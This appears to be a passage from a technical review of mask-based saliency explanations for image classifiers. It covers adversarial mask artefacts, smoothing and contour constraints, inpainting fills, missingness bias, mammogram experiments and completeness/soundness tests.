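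Byra and Skibbe report no test for adversarial masks, and some of their results show that very different masks are still possible. They trained the network five times for each picture, and for some pictures different starting weights led to masks that did not overlap at all. They also required each new mask to avoid the previous ones, and the average share of the mask on the object fell from 68% for the first mask to 42% for the second and 30% for the third.

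For a photograph of a boat, successive masks covered parts of the boat, the water and the sky. Byra and Skibbe conclude that the network associates boats with their surroundings. This is plausible, since boats usually appear on water, but a search that cannot use the boat must select another region. Testing the sky region in other pictures would help show whether it is real evidence for a boat.

### A mask drawn as one contour

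The strictest method in this group is *Extremal Contours* by Karimzadeh and colleagues, from November 2025. It gives up pixel values and describes the mask by its outline. The outline surrounds a centre $c$, and its distance from the centre in direction $\theta$ is

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + \mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta},$$

with a rescaling that keeps the distance positive. The constant $r_0$ gives a circle, and the term with number $k$ adds a ripple with $k$ bumps around it. The centre needs two numbers, the basic radius one, and each complex coefficient $w_k$ two, for a total of $2K+3$. With $K=5$, as in the main experiments, the whole mask has 13 parameters.

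The region is always star-convex, meaning a straight line from the centre to any point in the region stays inside it, so it is a single piece with no holes. An additional penalty, $\sum_k k^2|w_k|^2$, discourages wavy outlines. The penalty is 25 times as large for a five-bump ripple as for a one-bump ripple of the same size.

The search compares the network's embedding (its internal description) of the picture before and after masking. The kept region should produce an embedding close to the original, and the picture without that region should produce a very different one. The border starts out wide and soft so that the search has a gradient across most of the picture, and it sharpens as the search proceeds.

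Karimzadeh and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO pictures, with ResNet-50 and DINO. The table gives the average share of each explanation's weight that fell on the labelled object. Extremal perturbations are the dense smooth masks in the comparison.

| Pictures and network | Extremal Contours | Extremal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.779 | 0.806 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.814 | 0.758 |
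| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| COCO, DINO | 0.652 | 0.538 |

The contour did better in three of the four comparisons, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all of them. Karimzadeh and colleagues also used two measures of how concentrated each explanation was. The dense masks were more concentrated on both measures in three comparisons, but for DINO on ImageNet the contour was more concentrated on one measure. On ImageNet, the dense masks' highest-ranked pixels lay on the object more often with both networks, and the dense masks also scored higher on faithfulness with ResNet-50 (0.091 against 0.050).

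The faithfulness scores for DINO don't show whether the contour or the dense masks are more faithful. The main results give 0.045 for the contour and −0.052 for the dense masks, but the appendix gives −0.033 and 0.010, which reverses the order. Both confidence intervals in the appendix include zero.

Karimzadeh and colleagues argue that the contour avoids adversarial masks because it can only select a compact, connected region. They did not test this claim directly, for example by searching for a contour that supports a wrong label. They started the search from nine positions in one picture, and every search ended on the same object. They also varied the penalty on wavy outlines, and the contours again ended on the same object. Both results suggest that the search is stable, but a strong artefact could also draw in searches from many starting points.

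The construction rules out speckles and fine checkerboards, but not a compact region that works for the wrong reason. As a rough illustration, if each of the 13 parameters can take 20 values, there are $N = 20^{13}$ possible contours. For contours of about 1,000 pixels in the linear example, the limit $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is about 280, more than the object's 200. The true maximum is lower because many of these contours overlap almost completely, but having few parameters doesn't by itself prove that the search is safe.

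### What smooth masks leave out

A star-convex outline can't follow a ring, a horseshoe or the gaps in a fence. Karimzadeh and colleagues also report a bias towards round shapes. Several contours can be combined by taking the highest mask value at each pixel, but the method still captures long, thin objects poorly. A contour has to include whatever lies between the informative parts, and dense masks did better for classes that differ only in fine detail.

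Coarse grids lose small features in a similar way. One value in a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so it can't separate a short printed word from the tissue beside it. *iGOS++* reports this problem in a network trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A coarse Grad-CAM map highlighted the chest, but the high-resolution *iGOS++* mask sometimes highlighted printed characters on the image instead.

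Khorram and colleagues then blurred an entire X-ray of a pneumonia patient, and the network classified it as "normal". When they restored only the text, the network classified it as "COVID-19". According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, removing such text from the data considerably improved the classifiers' performance on new images. The original network did use the text as evidence, and a mask smooth enough to look like a medical finding would have hidden that.

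### Smoothing that moves the mask

Too much smoothing can also put a mask in the wrong place. Sagemüller and Verdier smooth their mask sequences with a Gaussian filter after every step. When they applied strong smoothing to the mask for a photograph of a dog, it shrank to a single spot in a corner of the picture. The mask still included enough of the dog's head to preserve the class, but its highest point lay in front of the nose.

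Their explanation is that a mask in a corner gets a smaller penalty because most of its boundary falls outside the picture, where it isn't counted. The same happens with the total variation formula. A 10 by 10 block has a penalty of 40 in the middle of a picture but only 20 in a corner, where two of its sides have no neighbouring pixels.

The effect can be large. On 100 PASCAL VOC photographs, Sagemüller and Verdier tested masks that had to preserve the class when shown and remove it when hidden. With a 2-pixel filter, the masks' highest point fell on the right object 73.8% of the time. With a 7-pixel filter, this dropped to 52.4%, below the 71.4% achieved by always pointing at the centre. Keeping the 7-pixel filter but suppressing the mask near the picture's borders afterwards raised the figure to 76.4%.

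No rule gives the right amount of smoothing in advance, and the best amount depends on the search method. When Qi and colleagues multiplied both the area and total variation weights by 100 on a 28 by 28 grid, the insertion score rose from 0.542 to 0.570 with their own optimiser but fell from 0.534 to 0.521 with the ordinary one.

Sagemüller and Verdier propose a guide for choosing the filter width after the fact, without labelled objects. The researcher repeats the search with wider and wider filters until the separate group of suspiciously high scores disappears. In their experiment with paired mask sequences, that group disappeared at 5 pixels, and the masks pointed to the right object most often at 7. For the masks that had to pass both tests, the guide worked only after Sagemüller and Verdier suppressed the borders.

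## What replaces the hidden pixels, and tests on mammograms

Limits on size, sharpness and clustering all constrain the mask, but the problem may instead lie in the fill, which replaces the hidden pixels. A classifier is not trained on photographs with grey holes or blurred patches, so its response to one may mean little, whatever the shape of the mask. If this is what causes adversarial masks, a realistic fill should get rid of them without any limit on their shape. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) make this case in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, arguing that an explanation is unsatisfactory whenever it depends on inputs unlike the training data, because the classifier's behaviour on such inputs is ill-defined.

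### Plain fills

Filling the hidden pixels with a flat colour can add an artificial outline, and has no effect on a region that already has that colour. Shoshan and Ratner (2018) raise this objection in *Regularized adversarial examples for model interpretability*, and add that a dark or blurred patch in a medical scan doesn't always mean an absence of evidence.

When Chang and colleagues ran the 2017 method, the artefacts were stray lines away from the object with a noise fill, and small patches and isolated pixels with a blurred fill. Blur has softer edges than a flat colour, but it leaves much of the content in place. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) could still roughly recognise the subject of photographs they had blurred all over. If the classifier can too, a blurred fill makes the hidden region look less important than it is.

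Gupta and colleagues fill the hidden region with part of another photograph. This gives the region natural textures but also creates a seam where the two pictures meet, and the second picture may introduce another object.

Plain fills were far from neutral in tests on sound classifiers. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replaced entire recordings with a fill and looked at what three classifiers detected, in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*. One classifier labelled a fill of zeros "Silence" with a confidence of 0.61. It usually labelled noise "White noise", and it usually labelled a fill that held each frequency at its average loudness "Mains hum".

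They then hid only parts of each recording and tracked all 527 class scores. Between 41% and 77% of the change in these scores was at right angles to the straight line from the fully filled recording's scores to the original's. A method that follows a single class score misses this part of the change.

### Inpainting

Chang and colleagues treat the hidden pixels as unknown and average the class score over what might have been there:

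$$p(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat x \sim p(\hat x \mid x_{\text{kept}})}\big[f_c(x_{\text{kept}}, \hat x)\big].$$

An inpainting network supplies the guesses $\hat x$. It requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present, so the mask can't partly hide a pixel. The FIDO method therefore learns a probability of keeping each pixel. In each of 300 rounds, it draws a batch of random binary masks from these probabilities, inpaints the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities.

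The earlier linear example, in which replacing a pixel changes the score by 1 in a random direction, suggests why this should help. Suppose that a flat fill differs from a typical pixel by 0.35, while an inpainter's guess at one isolated pixel, based on its neighbours, is off by only 0.02. The pixel's effect shrinks in proportion, to about 0.057, so 1,000 well-chosen isolated pixels now change the score by −57 instead of −1,000. Hiding the whole object still changes its pixels substantially, because the inpainter has to paint background over it. If the effect of hiding the object stays at −200, its mask now lowers the score more than the isolated pixels do. An area weight of 0.06 would then rule out every isolated pixel and leave the object. With a flat fill, raising the area weight rules out the object first. In grass or fur, neighbours predict a pixel less well, so the protection is weaker.

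Chang and colleagues compared six fills within FIDO on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They measured localisation error and a saliency metric that Dabkowski and Gal had proposed. To compute the metric, they cropped each picture to the smallest box around the mask, enlarged the crop to full size and classified it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the picture (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower scores are better, and they come from small boxes and confident classifications.

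| Fill | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the dataset | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Inpainting by an autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Inpainting by a GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The GAN, a network that learned to produce convincing pictures by competing with a second network, was the strongest inpainter. Its masks came first on the saliency metric and last on localisation. Chang and colleagues expected some mismatch, since these masks keep small informative parts and some context, while people draw boxes around whole objects. The masks from every other fill did worse on the saliency metric than a fixed box at the centre of the picture, which scored 0.414.

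The 2017 method gained much less from the same inpainter. Chang and colleagues combined the two by treating pixels with mask values below a threshold as hidden. On 1,000 pictures, the method's saliency metric, where lower is better, ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the threshold, compared with −0.092 for FIDO.

FIDO also keeps the usual limits on shape, by default optimising a 56 by 56 grid with a total variation penalty. Without the penalty, average-colour masks needed a coarser grid than GAN masks to avoid artefacts, though the GAN masks still had small artefacts outside the object. Adding the penalty further reduced what Chang and colleagues call adversarial artefacts, but a strong penalty risked erasing real signal.

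They also found more artefacts in deletion masks than in preservation masks, especially with the average-colour fill. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because a mask can lower the score of one class by raising any of the other 999. A realistic fill leaves fewer ways to do this but doesn't change the objective.

Phang and colleagues found that inpainting helped their trained masking networks less. Neither of two neural inpainters improved localisation much, although one improved the saliency metric. When they kept training the classifier on masked pictures, it could learn to handle unnatural holes. Such training may therefore partly replace realistic fill, but only if researchers can retrain the classifier.

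### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues measured the damage that plain fills do before any search begins. They use the term "missingness bias" for cases where a classifier's output depends on the "missing" regions instead of the remaining content. When they blacked out square patches in a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The classification was wrong whether they removed the most salient patches, the least salient or a random selection.

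The pattern held across 10,000 ImageNet pictures. When a random half of each picture was blacked out, the answers were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Filling the hidden half with average or random colours gave much the same result. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and very large patches also reduced it.

With a vision transformer, researchers can leave out parts of a picture instead of filling them in. This type of network cuts a picture into patches, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, tags each with its position, and can process any number of them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually kept its original answer even with large parts of the picture missing, and when the answer changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. But each patch must be either kept or left out, so the method doesn't work with the in-between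 mask values that gradient descent needs.

They also tested LIME, a popular method that hides random combinations of segments and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. They repeated it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, LIME's top-ranked segments agreed between colours hardly more than random rankings would.

They optimised deletion masks for ResNet-50 on a 14 by 14 grid, with a black fill and penalties on area and total variation. Blacking out the masks' highest-ranked patches changed the classifier's answer no faster than blacking out random patches. The penalties therefore did not make up for the poor fill. The masks may still have been better than chance, because the test also uses black patches, which change ResNet-50's answer wherever they are. Retraining the network on pictures with missing patches made the same test informative for LIME, but the explanations then apply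 to the retrained network rather than the original.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) had the same difficulty with breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They computed deletion scores, where lower is better, by removing patches in the order given by each of several heat maps. When they filled the removed patches with black, the heat maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead removed the patches from the transformer's computation, the two best heat maps scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512. Their classifier was only 57% accurate on 116 test scans, but the gap between the best heat maps and the random order grew a lot, from 0.009 to 0.176.

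Missingness bias is related to adversarial masks but is a separate problem, because it appears even when the holes are random. An optimiser can do more damage with the same kind of hole, because it can choose the holes whose side effects lower the objective most.

### Calibration and photorealistic fill

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to correct the classifier's output and leave the fill alone. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer with and without masking:

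$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of complete pictures that the classifier assigns to class $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of masked ones. If a classifier calls half of the complete scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. Their main example is a classifier of brain scans. Black patches push it towards "healthy" even when the tumour remains visible.

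Their correction, MCal, replaces the vector of raw class scores $z$ with $Wz+b$. They choose the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that the corrected answer on a masked picture matches the original answer on the complete one. The fitting problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Across medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining, though retraining was better on the brain scans. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the input that is hidden, because the bias grows with that fraction.

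A correction of this kind can't do much about adversarial masks. Suppose a classifier has a single raw score $z$ and the correction is $wz+b$ with a positive $w$. Among masks that hide the same share of the picture, the one with the lowest score before the correction still has the lowest score after it, so a search with a fixed area would return the same mask. With several classes, the correction mixes their scores and can change the order of the masks, but the correction still depends only on average behaviour under random masks.

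In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) add LaMa, a newer and better inpainter, to LIME. For a photograph classified as "band-aid", LIME ranked the plaster itself as the most important segment with LaMa, but not with any of the eight plain fills they tried.

They also found a new type of failure, in which the fill restores what the mask was meant to remove. One mask covered three rose hips but left thin traces of their edges, and LaMa painted the fruit back in from these traces. A deletion test would then suggest that the rose hips didn't matter. When the mask was widened by a few pixels to hide the traces, LaMa painted background instead. A mask for use with a good inpainter may therefore have to be slightly larger than the evidence, which conflicts with the goal of using the smallest possible mask.

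Lindl and colleagues measured realism by comparing a network's internal features for real and altered pictures. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for flat colours and 56.5 for an older inpainter, so an inpainter can be less realistic than a flat colour. The explanations improved less than the realism did. On 100 photographs, the average saliency metric (lower is better) was −1.82 for LaMa with masks widened by 3 pixels, against −1.63 for ordinary LIME. Repeated runs agreed slightly less with LaMa than with flat colours. Because LIME hides whole segments, these results show that a better fill can help a search that already uses connected regions, but not what it would do for a search over single pixels.

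Any inpainter also adds its own bias about what belongs in a scene. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects from pictures to compare people with AI models, checks for this by regenerating all the altered pictures with a second inpainter of a different type, and the main result held.

### Healthy tissue as the fill

Mammograms are a useful test case because radiologists have outlined the lesions in large public collections. Lesions also vary greatly in size. A mass is a solid lump, while a calcification is a speck of calcium. Shoshan and Ratner, whose scans average about 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, note that a calcification may fill a single pixel and still be valuable evidence.

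Major and colleagues combined realistic fill with limits on the mask's shape. They trained an inpainter only on healthy mammograms, so it fills any hole with healthy-looking tissue. Its filters use only the visible pixels in their window and rescale the result according to how many there are. They then searched for a mask whose inpainting makes the classifier label the scan healthy, while penalizing the mask's total variation and size.

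They first checked the inpainter by measuring the classifier's area under the ROC curve, the probability that it scores a random scan with a mass higher than a random healthy one. Inpainting healthy tissue barely changed this value, from 0.89 on the original scans to 0.88, but inpainting inside the masses clearly lowered it, to 0.83.

They then computed masks for the 334 test scans with masses and compared them with the radiologists' outlines. One measure was the average distance between the centre of the lesion and the centres of the mask's connected regions. The other was the Hausdorff distance. For a mask $A$ and a lesion $B$, it is

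$$H(A,B)=\max\Big\{\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\|a-b\|,\; \max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}\|a-b\|\Big\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance between the mask and the lesion is the largest distance from any point in either one to the nearest point in the other. A single stray mask pixel 300 pixels from the lesion makes it at least 300 pixels.

The table gives both distances in pixels. One of the two heat maps comes from gradients and the other (CAM) from the network's final layers. Each includes only its top 10% of pixels.

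| Method | Distance between centres | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting with both shape penalties | 137.1 | 227.1 |
| Inpainting without them | 163.3 | 328.1 |
| Gradient heat map | 166.3 | 328.9 |
| CAM heat map | 144.1 | 232.2 |

Without the shape penalties, the masks became scattered and noisy, and they were almost as far from the lesions as a gradient heat map. Limits on shape were therefore still needed even with realistic fill. The Hausdorff distance exaggerates the difference because a single speck can greatly increase it, but the distance between centres also rose by 26 pixels.

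In this ablation, Major and colleagues switched off both penalties together, so the effects of size and clustering can't be separated, although they report that the masks were especially sensitive to the weight on total variation. They didn't run the reverse test, with the penalties on and a plain fill, because they considered blur and noise unsuitable for mammograms. The full method is also less precise than its rank suggests. Its average distance of 137 pixels is almost a fifth of the diagonal of the 576 by 448 pixel scans, and the coarse CAM map did nearly as well.

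Lenis and colleagues, from the same group, made the limits on shape stricter. They trained a network that produces a mask in one pass, capped the mask's area, and applied an operation that makes it compact and connected. Their masks had an average Hausdorff distance of 188.1 pixels, compared with 240.8 for the best version of the gradient heat map and 243.8 for that of Grad-CAM. They also counted a lesion as found if a box around part of the mask overlapped the lesion's box by at least an eighth of the two boxes' combined area. Their masks scored 0.45 on this measure, and the best heat map scored 0.30.

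The figure of 188.1 is lower than Major and colleagues' 227.1 on a test set of the same size, but the methods differ in more than mask shape. The connected masks covered 7% of the breast on average, compared with 2% for the earlier ones. Lenis and colleagues did not test their method without the limits, so their result is weaker evidence for constraints than the ablation.

Neither study tested single-pixel evidence. Both used only masses in the mammograms and shrank the scans. Reducing a scan of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels to 576 by 448 merges about 93 pixels into one, so a single-pixel calcification would largely disappear before the image reached the classifier.

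### Perturbing the mammogram directly

Shoshan and Ratner drop the fill altogether. They run an ordinary adversarial attack, in which each pixel may take any valid value, and regularise it so that it changes few pixels in few places. For an original scan $x$ and a perturbed scan $x'$, they first calculate a soft measure of whether each pixel has changed:

$$S_u = \frac{2}{1+e^{-\gamma(|x_u-x'_u|-\varepsilon)}} - 1, \qquad \gamma = 30,\ \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

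An unchanged pixel has a value of about −0.15, and a pixel that has changed by 0.2 has a value of about 0.99. The search then minimises

$$f_c(x') + \alpha \sum_u S_u + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(S),$$

where $c$ is the class "malignant". Because $S$ depends on whether a pixel changed and hardly on how much, one large change costs little more than a moderate one. This discourages the faint, widespread patterns that an ordinary area penalty tolerates. The explanation consists of the pixels that changed by at least $\varepsilon$. A second search then starts again from the original scan, may change only those pixels, and minimises the class score alone. This makes sure that the result doesn't depend on smaller changes elsewhere.

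They compared this with the 2017 mask method on a validation set of about 2,000 mammograms. The last column of the table shows the share of each explanation's connected regions that touched a lesion. The dark fill replaces hidden pixels with the lowest value in the scan.

| Method | Weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ | Share of pixels changed | Remaining malignancy score | Regions touching a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
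| Mask with blurred fill | 40, 120 | 19.1% | 0.076 | 11.9% |
| Mask with dark fill | 40, 120 | 6.1% | 0.088 | 27.0% |
| Regularised attack | 0.01, 0.2 | 2.0% | 0.0003 | 13.9% |
| Regularised attack | 6, 120 | 0.04% | 0.029 | 29.1% |
| Regularised attack | 40, 120 | 0.01% | 0.017 | 38.2% |

Heavier penalties raised the share of regions that touched a lesion from 13.9% to 38.2%, even though the attack changed about 1/200 as many pixels and so was less likely to touch a lesion by accident. But even with the heaviest penalties, more than 60% of the regions touched no lesion. With equal weights, the dark fill did more than twice as well as the blurred one.

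Shoshan and Ratner observe that their method produces noise-like adversarial patterns, mostly inside well-localised patches. Such a patch can be small, connected and on the lesion, and still lower the malignancy score by adding a pattern instead of removing the lesion. Its position may be informative if the classifier is most sensitive where it finds its evidence, but the fall in the score doesn't show that the lesion had raised it.

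### What closeness to a lesion measures

Like the pointing game, these distances and hit rates measure agreement with people, in this case radiologists. If a classifier relies on a printed label or on the tissue around a tumour, a faithful mask will score badly.

The researchers know this and give reasons for the measure. Major and colleagues want a map to be informative to radiologists as well as faithful, and they use closeness to a lesion to test whether it is informative. Lenis and colleagues set their overlap threshold low because a good classifier probably concentrates on the edges and surroundings of a mass, so its map would overlap the outline only modestly. Shoshan and Ratner wanted to know whether their attack had fooled the classifier "in nonsensical ways". They accept that the measure is not enough by itself, since the classifier may be flawed and legitimate evidence may lie outside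 the outline.

They therefore add a second score, which sums the share of pixels changed, the total variation of the changed area and the remaining class score. Their method did best on this score by a wide margin, but their search minimises nearly the same quantity. The result shows that the search worked, but gives little evidence about whether the explanation is true.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) measures location and reliance separately for three types of classifier on 1,345 mammogram views with malignant lesions. The reliance test fills in the lesion and a 5-millimetre margin from the surrounding tissue and records how far the malignancy score falls. It then subtracts the average fall when regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast are filled in. A positive result means the classifier depends more on the lesion than on other tissue.

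In dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour, the highest point of a Grad-CAM map was on or near the lesion in 44% of views, compared with 58% in other breasts. The classifiers also relied less on the lesions in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed a lesion may have correctly shown what the classifier used. Much of the gap arose because calcifications, which were harder to mark with the maps, are more common in dense breasts. Relative to the rest of the breast, a mass received about 3.5 times as much saliency per pixel as a calcification.

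These were heat maps, but the reliance test would also work for optimised masks. On the scans of Major and colleagues, it could show whether the masks far from a lesion were wrong or the classifier was using something other than the lesion.

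## Can a constrained mask argue for the wrong label?

Searching for a mask that supports a label the classifier rejects is a more direct check than measuring a mask's closeness to a lesion. If the same search finds such a mask, its mask for the correct label is weaker evidence, because the method can apparently support any label it is given. Wagner and colleagues ran this kind of check for the least likely class, but they did not limit the size or shape of the masks. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar check on masks with such limits.

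### Completeness and soundness

The two scores, completeness and soundness, are named after properties of proof systems in logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one. For a saliency method, the statement is that the classifier gives picture $x$ the label $c$, and the proof is the mask the method produces for $c$. The class score $f_c(x)$ measures how true the statement is. The method therefore has to produce a mask for every label, including those the classifier rejects.

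To test a mask, Gupta and colleagues keep its highest-ranked pixels, turn the rest grey and record the probability of $c$. They repeat this for every number of kept pixels, from one to the complete picture, and average the results. With $g_c$ for this average, the completeness $\alpha$ and the soundness $\beta$ of a mask are

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\max(g_c,\varepsilon_1)}{f_c(x)},\,1\right\}, \qquad \beta = \min\left\{\frac{\max(f_c(x),\varepsilon_2)}{g_c},\,1\right\}.$$

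Completeness is low if the mask fails to support a label that the classifier assigns. Soundness is low if the mask gives a label a much higher probability than the full picture does. The thresholds $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ keep labels with negligible probabilities from dominating the scores. To score a whole method, Gupta and colleagues take the worst score across labels for each picture and average over the pictures.

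One of their examples is a photograph that the classifier labels "desk" with a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" with 0.13. They compare two versions of their own method, with total variation weights of 0.001 and 0.01, and set both thresholds to zero. The average probability of "desk" is 0.70 with the weakly smoothed mask and 0.65 with the strongly smoothed one, so their completeness is 1 and 0.97. By this measure the weakly smoothed mask is slightly better.

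The masks for "desktop computer" reverse the order. The weakly smoothed mask raises the probability from 0.13 to 0.29, for a soundness of about 0.44, while the strongly smoothed mask raises it only to 0.15. The printed soundness of the strongly smoothed mask is 0.89, although the rounded probabilities give 0.87.

### What smoothing and coarse grids contribute

Gupta and colleagues then used a ResNet50 network to score several methods on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their full method penalises area and total variation, fills the hidden pixels from random training images, and optimises a 56 by 56 grid that it enlarges to full size. The thresholds were 0.01 for completeness and 0.001 for soundness.

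| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Full method without the coarse grid | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Full method with a tenth of the total variation weight | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Full method with a grey fill during the search | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues' masking network | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random ranking of the pixels | 0.38 | 0.69 |

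The coarse grid and the heavier smoothing penalty each raise soundness considerably and lower completeness only a little. The usual measures would have favoured dropping the grid and weakening the smoothing. The insertion score, for example, was 0.74 for the full method, 0.77 without the coarse grid and 0.80 with weaker smoothing. Until this experiment, the main argument for smoothing was that it makes masks look natural to people, but the gain in soundness is a reason to use it that doesn't depend on human judgement.

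A random ranking scores 0.69 for soundness because it doesn't support any particular label. That is higher than the full method's score without its coarse grid, so soundness means little unless completeness is also high. The average can also hide complete failures on individual pictures. If the classifier gives a label a probability of 0.001 or less and a mask raises it to 0.5, the soundness for that picture is only 0.002. An average of 0.84 would therefore allow failures of this size on up to 16% of pictures, and an average of 0.58 on up to 42%.

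Phang and colleagues' masking network matches the best soundness score, but this is less impressive because the network doesn't receive a label. It returns the same mask for a picture whichever label is being tested. In a photograph with elephants and zebras, its mask keeps both animals. Such a mask can't be tailored to a wrong label, so it seldom raises that label's probability. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method reuse the correct label's mask for other labels, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall. They therefore suggest also checking completeness for labels other than the classifier's first choice that have a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one mask do badly on this check.

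In a separate test on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 network, the total variation constraint raised soundness more than the coarse grid did. Soundness was 0.19 with neither constraint, 0.38 with the coarse grid alone, 0.70 with total variation alone and 0.75 with both. For this test, Gupta and colleagues used a soundness threshold of 0.1 and scored only the two most probable labels. Completeness fell from 0.97 with neither constraint to 0.71 with both. They describe the loss of completeness as small, which fits the Imagenette results better than these ImageNet results.

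### Wrong labels that survive smoothing

The same paper contains clear failures of the total variation penalty. A CIFAR-10 network classified one picture as "ship" and another as "bird", each with a probability of at least 0.99. The probabilities of "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird were at most 0.00001. Even with the penalty, the mask for "cat" reached an average probability of about 0.18 across mask sizes, and the mask for "frog" reached about 0.71. Since no probability exceeds 1, an average of 0.71 means that "frog" had a probability above 0.5 for at least 42% of the mask sizes.

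These are two chosen examples, but the averages over many pictures are also poor. The table combines two evaluations that use a soundness threshold of 0.1. The first covers the two most probable labels and all mask sizes. The second covers the worst label and only masks that keep 20% to 60% of the picture.

| Total variation weight | Completeness, two leading labels | Soundness, two leading labels | Soundness, worst label |
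|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

With this threshold, soundness can't go below 0.10, and a mask scores 0.10 only if it makes the network certain of a wrong label. An average of 0.10 therefore means that, for nearly every picture, the search found a mask that made the network almost certain of a wrong label. Even with the heaviest smoothing, the average of 0.19 corresponds to a probability of roughly one half for the wrong label.

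Several differences between the experiments could explain the large contrast with Imagenette. The CIFAR-10 masks had no coarse grid. The CIFAR-10 network also has only ten labels, so if it gives a strange masked picture a low probability of being a ship, the rest of the probability has to go to the other nine. A network trained on all of ImageNet can assign that probability to "crossword puzzle" instead, which doesn't count against a mask if the test covers only the ten Imagenette labels. The good Imagenette scores may therefore be partly due to which labels the test included.

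### When the rejected label is partly right

Low soundness doesn't always indicate an artefact. The softmax makes labels compete, so a network may give "elephant" nearly all the probability for a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. A mask that keeps only the zebra will greatly raise the probability of "zebra". Its soundness will be low, although the zebra is in the picture and the network recognises it. Gupta and colleagues show masks of this kind and count them as an advantage of their method. They leave to later work how to define soundness for pictures with several correct labels.

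Some researchers deliberately look for masks that support a label the classifier did not choose. *Less is More* (2025) takes pictures that a model has misclassified and searches for a compact region that, when shown alone, makes the model predict the true label. The rest of the picture is a candidate cause of the mistake. However, the search could also succeed by creating an artefact that resembles the true class. To check for this, a researcher could search the same pictures for regions that support labels of objects that do not appear in them. If those searches succeed as often, the region found for the true label explains little about the mistake.

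### A theorem about connected masks

Gupta and colleagues also prove that connectedness can help in a simple case with no images at all. A linear classifier has $d$ inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$, and it answers $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. The inputs and the weights each form a vector of length 1, and no entry is larger than $10/\sqrt d$. For the correct label $y$, the classifier has a margin $\gamma$, which means that

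$$y\sum_i w_i x_i \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A mask keeps some of the inputs and sets the others to zero. It supports a label if the remaining terms add up to a number with that label's sign. If the mask can keep any inputs, it can support the wrong label by keeping only terms with the wrong sign. The theorem therefore restricts the mask to one unbroken interval of length $L$, after a random shuffle of the inputs. For some constant $C$ and any small probability $\delta$:

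- If $L \ge C\gamma^{-2}\ln(1/\delta)$, some interval of length $L$ supports the correct label, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- If $L \ge C\gamma^{-2}\ln(d/\delta)$, no interval of length $L$ supports the wrong label, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof relies on the shuffle, which makes the $L$ terms in any one interval a random sample of all $d$ terms. The average of all $d$ terms favours the correct label, and the probability that a sample's average has the wrong sign falls exponentially with $L$, as $e^{-k\gamma^2L}$ for some constant $k$. There are at most $d$ intervals of length $L$, so the probability that any of them has an average of the wrong sign is at most $d\,e^{-k\gamma^2L}$, which is below $\delta$ once $L$ is large enough.

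Suppose there are 50,176 inputs whose terms are all the same size, and 60% of them favour the correct label. The margin is then 0.2, and a standard inequality gives $k = 1/2$. The chance that even one interval of 772 inputs supports the wrong label is below 1%. But a mask that can pick its inputs freely can always support the wrong label by choosing 772 of the roughly 20,000 terms that favour it.

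The theorem supports compact masks less than it seems to, because it shuffles the inputs at random. Inputs that are neighbours after the shuffle usually come from all over the original picture, so the interval would look like scattered dots. The mask is safe because there are only about 50,000 intervals to choose from. Any other short list of masks, fixed before the search, would be just as safe, and requiring compact masks is one way to shorten the list.

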